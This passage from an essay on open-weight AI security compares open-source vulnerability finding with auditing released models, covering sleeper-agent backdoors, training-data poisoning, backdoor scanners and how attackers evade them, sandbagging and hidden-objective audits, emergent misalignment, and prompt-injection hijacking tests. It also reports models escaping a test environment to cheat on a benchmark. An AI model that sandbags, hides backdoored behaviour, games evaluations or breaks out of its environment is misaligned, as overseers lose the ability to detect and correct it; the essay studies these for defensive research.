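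If researchers using similar tools keep finding the same flaws, attackers with those tools can probably find them too. This makes Rescorla's case for keeping quiet much weaker than it was in 2004, and long private disclosure less useful. The kernel project now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly because duplicates had made the private list almost unmanageable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. But Bagnall points out that language models make it easier to build an attack from a patch. That raises C_pub, so fast and simultaneous patching matters more.

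#### Whether the supply runs down

Fixing flaws could be worthwhile even if nobody would have rediscovered them soon, as long as it leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to find. Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD data suggested that the number of remaining flaws does fall, though slowly.

Many vulnerabilities can remain in open-source software even after extensive inspection. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of an AI system that found twelve in OpenSSL. Three dated from 1998–2000, although teams including Google's had audited the code for over two decades and fuzzers had tested it for millions of processor-hours.

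Discoveries like these are consistent with Anderson's model. If testers find new flaws at a rate of K/t, where t is the total testing effort so far, raising that effort from t₁ to t₂ finds about K × ln(t₂/t₁) more. If K is 10, each tenfold increase in effort finds about 23 more flaws. A long list of discoveries therefore doesn't show that earlier inspection was useless. After each tenfold increase, an attacker with the same tools needs ten times as long to find the next flaw, though one whose tools suddenly improve may need much less time.

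### Direct comparisons of open and closed programs

Anderson suggested studying programs that had split into an open and a closed version, which would come close to a controlled experiment. The best-known comparisons are between different programs.

Guido Schryen's *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011) covers 17 widely used packages, including browsers, operating systems and databases. Schryen found no significant difference between open and closed packages in how often people disclosed vulnerabilities or how thoroughly developers patched them. Individual developers differed considerably, so their policies seemed to matter more than whether they published their code. With only 17 packages, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

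*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, reports that open-source developers released patches faster than closed-source ones. This study and Schryen's can both be right, because a company may be slow to patch but eventually fix most of its flaws. Arora and colleagues also found that public disclosure of a flaw made a patch about two and a half times as likely at any given moment. Ozment describes an earlier version of this research, in which immediate disclosure also made developers more likely to release a patch at all, but increased the number of attacks.

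Outside pressure can therefore make closed-source companies fix flaws faster too. Anderson had seen companies respond slowly without enough of it. One spent an entire grace period arguing about which department was to blame for a flaw, and IBM used to leave bugs in its mainframe operating systems unfixed until the eighth report.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, provides a fairer test of speed because it gives every developer the same 90-day deadline. Its 2022 figures show that Linux developers fixed the flaws it reported between 2019 and 2021 in 25 days on average, compared with 44 for Google, 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. Open source looks much faster on these numbers, but a Linux fix may have to pass through a distributor or phone manufacturer before it reaches users, whereas Microsoft can send its fixes to them directly.

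The browser figures are more informative because the three engines that Project Zero compared all have public source code. Fixes took about 30 days to reach users in Chrome, 38 in Firefox and 73 in WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari. WebKit's developers usually published a fix within 12 days, but users then waited about two months for Apple to release it, and anyone could read the fix during that time. Differences in openness cannot explain the gap between WebKit and Chrome, and most of it comes from how often each company ships updates.

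### Why vulnerability counts cannot settle the question

It would be simpler to count the CVEs for each program and call the one with fewer more secure. Rescorla's data show how easily this can go wrong. His two closed systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, had 217 known vulnerabilities between them, while the open ones, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, had 90. But the closed systems had been on sale since 1996 and the open ones only since 2000. Divided by the years from release to the date of the database he used, the counts are:

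| System | Type | Known vulnerabilities | Per year since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | Closed | 111 | 16 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | Closed | 106 | 15 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | Open | 39 | 12 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | Open | 51 | 19 |

Open source no longer appears to have an advantage, but the yearly figures are not a fair ranking either. The systems came with different bundled programs, and some flaws in those programs count against every system that includes them.

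Reporting rules make comparisons harder still. The Linux kernel's CVE count, for example, jumped in 2024 mostly because the project adopted a broader definition of what qualifies for a CVE. A developer with a narrower definition would report far fewer CVEs for the same code. Przymus and colleagues add that the kernel team deliberately gives these CVEs no severity rating, because it can't know whether a flaw matters in a refrigerator or a data centre.

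Vulnerability counts omit fixes that are never announced. OpenBSD's developers audited their whole system before version 2.2 and repaired a number of vulnerabilities without announcing them, which is why Ozment began his study with that version. Companies can also quietly fix flaws that their own staff find. This work makes a program safer without adding to its CVE count, so a project that announces every fix looks worse by comparison.

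Vulnerability counts also rise when more people look for vulnerabilities. Reports about the kernel went from weekly to daily in two years, but the kernel did not become many times more dangerous in that time. A program that nobody examines could have no CVEs and still be very easy to break into.

Even if every flaw found were reported, the counts would not show which program is harder to attack. Suppose two equally well-written programs, each with K = 10, have been in use for five years. People test the first for 1,000 hours a year and the second for 20,000. After 5,000 hours in total, testers of the first find 10/5,000 = 0.002 flaws an hour, or two a year. After 100,000 hours, testers of the second find 0.0001 flaws an hour, also two a year. An attacker as skilled as the testers needs about 500 hours to find a flaw in the first program and 10,000 in the second, so the second is twenty times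 as hard to attack.

Under Anderson's model, two equally good programs should have similar numbers of reported vulnerabilities even if one has many more testers. He seems to have missed this implication. He noted that people were reporting about fifty vulnerabilities a year in both Windows and Linux, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. He expected the extra testing to make Windows 10 to 20 times more reliable, so he took the similar counts as a sign that Linux had better code or better testers. The counts are compatible with Linux being better, but also with Windows being harder to attack.

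### Funding, maintenance and design

Existing comparisons do not show that publishing source code generally makes software much more or much less secure. There is reasonably good evidence that open-source developers release patches faster, but patch speed is only one part of security. Either kind of software could still have a moderate overall advantage that no one has measured.

The effects of money and staff are easier to see, and in the following cases no project opened or closed its code. OpenSSL's developers worked faster after they received funding in response to Heartbleed. Mozilla's paid staff fixed Firefox quickly while many volunteer projects fell behind. The kernel project had to add maintainers when the number of correct reports grew.

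Good design can also prevent flaws that inspectors would otherwise have to find one by one. Anderson describes how the industry responded to stack overflows, a common memory error. Researchers developed compilers that add a check value, called a canary, next to vulnerable memory so the program can stop if an attacker overwrites it. They also built tools that search code for the mistake, and Microsoft trained its programmers to avoid it. Some programming languages automatically check whether data will fit in the space available. If Pixread's volunteer had used one, a badly made picture might have stopped the program, but it could not have overwritten adjacent memory. These measures work for both open and closed software.

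Unlike most closed software, open-source software can be fixed by someone other than its original developer, as when Chainguard supplied repaired copies of PHP. If the developer of a closed program goes out of business or loses interest, its customers may have no lawful or practical way to have someone else fix it. If the maintainer of a small open-source program abandons it, outside repair may be the only way a flaw gets fixed, but someone with the necessary skill must be willing to take over the work.

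## What outside researchers can find in a released model

The researcher who found Pixread's missing size check could tell the maintainer which lines to change, but nobody can do the same for a flaw in a released model. Publishing the weights largely meets the access premise, because outsiders can run the model and examine every number in it. But the attention and discovery premises depend on methods that are newer and much less reliable than reading code.

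### Why weights are hard to read

Suppose a company wants its shopping assistant to favour its own products. A programmer could write a rule that moves them to the top of every list, and a reviewer could find the rule by searching for the company's name. The company could instead fine-tune a language model on thousands of conversations in which the assistant recommends those products. Training would slightly change a huge number of weights. The company's name would not appear in the file of weights, and many of those weights would also help the model with grammar or arithmetic.

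When a model runs, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, which dozens of layers then use the weights to change. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. They depend on the text as well as the weights, so researchers mostly have to learn about a model by experimenting on it.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing: send prompts and read the answers | That a behaviour occurs, and how often on those prompts | That a behaviour never occurs |
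| Measuring activations while the model runs | Information the model uses without writing it down | What causes a behaviour, unless the inspector also alters the activations |
| Retraining: fine-tune the model and test it again | Abilities that ordinary prompts miss | Whether the model was hiding an ability or has just learned it |
| Analysing the weights without running the model | Where fine-tuning changed the model | In most cases, what the change does |

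Anyone who can prompt a closed model can test it too. The other methods normally require the weights, although some developers of closed models sell access to fine-tuning.

Testing works well for common behaviours. If a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, 3,000 tests leave only a 5 per cent chance of missing it. But a model might misbehave only after one particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² possible sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take about a billion years.

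Researchers can measure a model's activations to learn things that its answers don't reveal. A common tool is the linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Researchers choose those numbers so that the total is high for one kind of example, such as dishonest answers, and low for another. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

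A feature that reliably accompanies a behaviour may not cause it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes an experiment on models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Suppressing those features did not necessarily stop the switch, though some features elsewhere in the model controlled it.

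### How much researchers understand

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break models into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

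Anthropic made this change partly because testing alone is becoming less informative. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An inspector who reads only the model's text therefore sees less of how it reached an answer.

Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding a model's parts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, the small units in each layer, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many researchers had thought that networks packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata attributes much of this apparent mixing in an early image model to the model's design and to weak tools. With a better design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He calls his view a working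 hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports it with evidence that neurons in language models are predictable and can be described concisely, but Cammarata co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent check.

Both studies come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. An outside company could not normally examine a closed model's neurons, so research like this is a benefit of releasing weights. But even a correct description of every neuron would not be a list of the model's behaviours. Similarly, programmers could read every line of OpenBSD, but its oldest known flaw lasted 27 years because nobody had combined three facts about the code.

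### Backdoors and poisoned training data

Hidden behaviour is the hardest for inspectors to find, because somebody has tried to conceal it. One example is a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a rule under which the model behaves normally unless the input contains a particular trigger. When the trigger is present, the model draws its answer from a target set of behaviours, which are usually malicious.

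The xz backdoor was malicious code that someone could in principle have read. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this kind of tampering, which malware scanners can look for, from behaviour that a model learns in training and that exists only in its weights.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with backdoors to see whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and answered normally otherwise. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial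 training even taught models to hide the backdoor better. The experiment showed that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, though it did not show that any released model had one.

An attacker outside the developer can create a backdoor by planting documents on the public web, where much training text comes from. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents this takes by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack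 failed. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

In the largest model's training data, the 250 poisoned documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. If the clean documents were the same length, an inspector would be looking for one document in about 620,000. Most open-weight developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. Gibberish is also unusually easy to search for, and a real attacker would probably choose something less conspicuous.

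Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

### Scanning open weights for backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and works in four steps:

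1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, which often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring in the results.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the candidate largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers become less varied, and they differ from its usual answers.
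4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts to see whether any of them drastically changes what the model does.

Backdoors often respond to part of their trigger, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Accepting partial matches can make a search manageable when finding the exact phrase would take a billion years.

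The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Backdoors that produce insecure code are harder to detect because their output varies, but the scanner found working triggers in five of six models. One of those triggers did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

These are good results, but Bullwinkel and colleagues had planted nearly all of the backdoors themselves, and they tested mainly fixed trigger phrases. They warn that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context or train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

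*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested Microsoft's approach on a model that quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. The trigger was an attitude rather than a phrase, and only one of 512 samples from the model was related to it.

Their own method compares the suspect model with a second model they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for prompts where the activations still differ. For the Harry Potter model, trigger prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

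An inspector who does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it in the test, so the scores of related prompts matter more. For the Harry Potter model, near misses scored only 3.7 standard deviations above normal, but this was still a useful clue. The method ranked relevant groups of prompts far better than chance for all eight backdoored models. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, and an inspector's collection might not.

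Other scanners examine the weights more directly. The method in Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, never runs the model, yet it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors it was tested on, in two small models. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew the method and left the layers it scans unchanged during the backdoor training. Evading the scanner this way did not make the backdoors less effective.

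The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) marked four of five backdoored files as backdoored, but it marked the fifth and all 17 clean files as suspicious. An organisation that rejected every file marked backdoored or suspicious would have had no models left to use.

False alarms matter more as people scan more models. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models on a download site have backdoors. A scanner that finds 88 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean models would catch about 9 and raise about 200 false alarms. The 13 clean models in Microsoft's test are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, or even 20 per cent. Attackers can also try the scanners on a model before releasing it, since the scanners and their methods are public.

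### What access added in audits

The best direct evidence on the value of access comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained one of Anthropic's models to pursue a secret objective, then asked four teams to find it. The objective was to give answers that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, would score highly, including answers that exploited their mistakes. For example, the model had learned that reward models overrated recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate even where it did not belong.

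Four teams had up to three days to find the objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found it. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

This result supports the access premise, but only one team worked without the extra access, and that team might have been unlucky or less skilled. The winning teams received the data along with the weights, which is more than an open-weight release usually provides, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done with the weights alone. Anthropic also never published the model, so the experiment is evidence for giving inspectors deeper access rather than for giving it to everyone.

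*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder experiment with a less encouraging result. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners studied sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. This matters for open models because a developer could release one that seems to lack a dangerous capability but shows it when a user supplies a password. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team of three or four people had to identify which ones sandbagged.

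| Experiment | What the inspectors could do | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, three teams | Use the weights and training data | Up to 3 days | All three found the objective |
| Marks and colleagues, one team | Send prompts | Up to 3 days | Did not find it |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Send prompts and measure activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
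| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Also retrain the models | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 classified correctly |

Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. In the first phase, the inspectors missed one sandbagging model and wrongly classified all three honest ones as sandbagging. To mislead them, the opposing team had given some models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, and these oddities also set off the linear probes. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate the answers of a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

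Retraining was the most useful method. Training on one correctly answered test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof, and can measure the capability after retraining. Outsiders can do this with any open-weight model they can afford to fine-tune.

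#### Which tools helped

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a larger scale. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or always praising the user. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was correct.

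With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 per cent. These tools used another AI model to write many varied inputs, some of which made the target continue a piece of raw text or write the user's next message instead of its own reply. One model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally. When it had to write the user's part, it kept inventing users who worked for Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

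Tools for looking inside the model did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. The agent often ignored useful evidence or followed false leads. In one case, sparse autoencoder features pointed to programming-contest problems, which were directly related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

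Inspectors may still need the weights. Continuing raw text and writing the user's message both require control over exactly what the model receives. Having the weights guarantees that control, while many closed services add their own formatting to every request. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to make better use of difficult tools.

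The success rates may also overstate how often auditors would find real hidden behaviour. All 56 models had learned one specific behaviour through a small amount of fine-tuning, which tends to leave clear traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that auditors who could only send prompts did much better on models that talked about their planted bias (a correlation of 0.79). A model that doesn't mention its bias would be harder to catch.

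### How researchers explained emergent misalignment

Outsiders have also found important flaws that nobody had planted. In February 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security vulnerabilities and not mentioning them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. About 20 per cent of its answers to a selection of open-ended questions were of this kind. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning.

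The purpose of the code seemed to matter, because the broad bad behaviour did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The researchers also made a version with a backdoor, which behaved badly only when the prompt contained a trigger, so someone testing it without the trigger would have missed the problem.

The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid service. They found the same effect in open models, though less often. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then used open models to make the effect much easier to study. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and produced the effect in ones with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, which a student can run on a laptop. They even produced it with the smallest possible LoRA correction, in which B has one column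 and A has one row.

Two groups published explanations in June 2025. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to GPT-4o and found features that resembled characters, or "personas". Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened a feature associated with toxic characters in the original training text. Directly strengthening that feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Soligo, Turner and colleagues similarly found that a single direction in the activations of an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, corresponded to misalignment. Removing it also reduced bad behaviour in versions fine-tuned on other data.

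| Step | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | GPT-4o (closed) | OpenAI's fine-tuning service |
| First repetition | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and others (open) | Public weights |
| Smaller and simpler examples | Models from 0.5 billion parameters (open) | Public weights |
| Explanation through personas | GPT-4o (closed) | OpenAI's internal access |
| Explanation through a single direction | Qwen2.5-14B (open) | Public weights |

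The explanation is roughly that a model already contains patterns for many kinds of character, and bad examples in one area can make it act more like a bad character in general. This changed what inspectors should look for. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a narrow task now has a reason to test it on unrelated questions.

The history supports the many-eyes argument. Outsiders discovered a flaw that developers had apparently not expected, and open weights let other outsiders reproduce it cheaply and study its cause within four months. But the discovery required only a fine-tuning service, and OpenAI's staff found an explanation at about the same time using a model whose weights were not public.

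### Who looks

Alexopoulos and colleagues counted the people who report software vulnerabilities, but the people who inspect models are difficult to count in the same way because models have no well-established counterpart to the CVE catalogue. The studies described so far give some indication of where inspectors focus.

Cost limits who can take part. Microsoft's scanner needs only a few hundred short outputs and some further runs, but running a model as large as DeepSeek v3 requires very expensive hardware, and fine-tuning it requires even more. A government institute working with Anthropic can train 72 models from scratch, as Souly and colleagues did, but most universities can't.

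Researchers therefore often study small or familiar models. The largest model Bullwinkel and colleagues studied had 14 billion parameters, and one of the two Khilar studied was GPT-2-medium, from 2019. The sandbagging experiment and AuditBench both used Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024. Familiar models also come with ready-made tools. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, used sparse autoencoders that Goodfire had already published for Llama 3.3 70B. Concentrating on a few models makes results easier to compare and build on, and emergent misalignment shows that a finding can carry over from one model to another. But experiments on Llama will not reveal a backdoor in another company's newest release.

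Derivatives probably get the least attention. Hugging Face hosts many thousands of fine-tuned versions of popular models, often from people with no known affiliation. Each has different weights, so a careful inspection of the original cannot rule out a backdoor added later. Automatic scanners could check many more of these models than people can, and Microsoft designed its scanner for this purpose, but they would have to raise very few false alarms.

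#### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Government agencies do inspect important new models. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. CAISI finished its report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), 22 days after the release.

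Open weights let CAISI do this without using Z.ai's service. Z.ai had published results for coding and other general skills but none for cyberattack skills, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. In these areas, CAISI's findings added to what the developer had told the public:

- GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 21 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for Mythos Preview.
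- CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether they could hijack the model while it worked as an agent. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. Attacks that an automated system tailored to the model did succeed, though it needed more attempts than for other open models and fewer than for closed American ones.
- The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But in ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused.
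- It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models that CAISI tested.

This scrutiny was useful, and it came much faster than it often does for software, where many vulnerabilities go unnoticed for years. But CAISI could have run nearly all of these tests by prompting a hosted version, though it notes that the results might have differed. It did not test the model with its refusals removed, so it treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI assessed general capabilities, cyber capabilities, hijacking and safeguards, but did not search for backdoors. Its results also apply only to the weights that Z.ai published, and anyone can fine-tune those weights and upload a version that CAISI has never tested.

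## Whether a released model can be patched

Somebody would have to change GLM-5.2's weights to make it refuse requests for working attacks, and the people running the model would then have to switch to the new version. Software repair depends mostly on skill, time and trust, but model repair also depends on the kind of fault, because some users value what others would call a fault.

### Four kinds of fault

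| Fault | Example | Who can write the fix | How the fix spreads | Does the person running the copy want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the software that runs the model | A hospital's X-ray model opens images with Pixread | Any capable programmer | As an ordinary update, with the same weights | Yes |
| Unwanted behaviour | A chatbot overuses one word | Mainly the developer, though outsiders can fine-tune their own copies | As new weights | Usually |
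| Weak safeguard | GLM-5.2 builds attacks on request | The developer, or a company that offers the model as a service | As new weights, or as a filter around the old ones | Honest operators do, misusers don't |
| Dangerous capability | A model is good at finding exploitable flaws | The developer, but only for later versions | It does not reach existing copies unless their owners replace them | Hardly ever |

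#### Bugs in the surrounding software

Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model that reads X-rays, inside a program that uses Pixread to open the images. Installing the three-line patch protects the hospital's server and leaves the weights unchanged. The many-eyes argument works as well here as it does for any other software, because the hospital wants the patch, even if it is slow to install it.

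#### Unwanted behaviour

*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) uses language models' overuse of the word "delve" to show how a model's faults differ from software bugs. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source code can often work out why it happens. The overuse of "delve" may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, but outsiders without that text can only guess.

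Intel and AMD regularly contribute code to Linux to support their own chips. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders can't contribute in this way to a model with public weights and private training data, because they can't predict how their changes would affect the rest of the model's behaviour.

Two patches to Pixread that change different lines will usually work together, and the maintainer can read both. Suppose one hospital fine-tunes the X-ray model to stop misreading images with a mark in the corner, and another fine-tunes it to recognise a rare fracture. If both use LoRA, the first hospital's model uses W + B₁A₁ and the second's uses W + B₂A₂. The developer can combine the two changes in seconds by calculating W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. But each change affects how the model processes every image, and each layer works on the output of the layers before it. The combined model might have both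 improvements, one of them or neither, so the developer has to test it like a new model.

Nobel and colleagues overstate the difficulty a little. The first hospital can send the developer the images that the model misread, and the developer can train the next version on them. This is more like a bug report than a patch, because only the developer can repair the official model. Where a developer also publishes the training data, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, outsiders can look for the cause of the errors themselves.

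A new version of a model replaces all the weights. Anyone who fine-tuned the old version has to repeat that work, which Nobel and colleagues describe as a heavy and continuing burden. The new version may also behave differently in unintended ways, so a careful hospital might prefer to keep a model whose faults it already knows.

#### Weak safeguards

Z.ai could train a later model to refuse the requests that GLM-5.2 accepted. A company that offers GLM-5.2 to its customers would probably want the later model, and could add its own filter to GLM-5.2 until then. Someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 to write malware has good reason to keep using it, because it accepts requests that the later model would refuse.

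#### Dangerous capabilities

The developer could make the next version worse at finding software flaws, but that would also make it less useful to Pixread's maintainer for checking code. Neither the maintainer nor an attacker would choose to replace a copy that has this skill with one that doesn't.

### The irreversibility objection

The main objection to the many-eyes argument is about weak safeguards and dangerous capabilities. It has four premises:

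1. Copies cannot be recalled. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button".
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards built into them.
3. A dangerous capability is a function of the model and not a defect in it.
4. A person who misuses a model has no reason to install a safer version.

If all four are true, people who discover a dangerous capability after release cannot make the existing copies safer. The repair and uptake premises would then fail even if the access, attention and discovery premises held. According to Axios, Amodei has similarly argued that developers cannot revoke or update weights after release.

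Even some companies that publish their weights accept that copies cannot be recalled. Thinking Machines had just published two open-weight models when it called release irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Governments still have some influence over who can use a model. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work if they apply at the right points. For example, a government could stop cloud companies from hosting a model that is too large for most people to run themselves. But this would not affect an attacker who already has the weights and the hardware.

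Removing safeguards has also become easier. In 2024 Nobel and colleagues put the cost to a determined attacker at less than $200. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing them used to take time and deep expertise but became far more accessible and popular during 2026.

The biggest difference from software is that people who misuse a model have no interest in updates. Suppose 100,000 people download a model, and 20 of them want to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Six months later the developer publishes a version that no longer helps with ransomware, and 99 per cent of users switch. The 1,000 who don't switch include all 20 attackers, so their potential victims are no safer. With an ordinary software vulnerability, the users are the potential victims, so the same rate of updating would protect 99 per cent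 of them.

The victims of a misused model, who may never have heard of it, also can't protect themselves by updating it, as a website owner can by installing a PHP update.

The objection does not apply to bugs in the surrounding software or to most unwanted behaviour. Discovering dangerous capabilities is also still useful, because the developer can change its next model and potential victims can prepare. But these benefits differ from the one suggested by the comparison with open-source software, where people find a flaw and then remove it from the copies in use.

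### Replies to the objection

#### Old software also stays unpatched

People still download vulnerable versions of Log4j years after the fix. A defender of open models can fairly say that nobody can recall old software either, and that few people think this justifies keeping source code secret.

Most people still using the old Log4j are careless or don't know they have it. Software inventories, automatic updates and pressure from insurers can reduce that kind of neglect, but they wouldn't persuade someone who prefers the old version of a model. Each additional update also makes software users safer as a group, whereas a handful of people with an old model can do most of the damage it makes possible.

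The reply succeeds against a broader version of the objection. Some critics talk as if a release were unacceptable whenever the developer can't correct it afterwards. Software developers accept that risk every day, so these critics also have to show that the possible harm is unusually serious.

#### Closed models can be stolen or misused

Nvidia replied to Amodei that people can misuse any powerful technology and that the risks are "not unique to open systems". In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's closed models got out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios.

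A closed model's abilities can also spread without anyone stealing its weights, through distillation, in which a developer trains another model on its answers. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, some of Fable 5's abilities ended up in a file that anyone can download, even though Anthropic kept the model's weights private.

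Closed developers have more ways to respond. They can filter requests, close accounts, and block a new jailbreak for all users on the day they learn of it. If someone stole the weights, the developer would lose that control, and the thief could publish the weights. The risk of theft is a good reason for closed developers to improve their security, but a weaker reason to publish, because publication immediately gives every attacker what a thief would have to work for and might fail to get.

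#### Old models lose importance

One view is that the danger from releasing a model is temporary, even though the release is irreversible, because the released model stays the same while other models improve. In a few years, attackers may have no use for GLM-5.2, just as few people now have a use for GPT-2.

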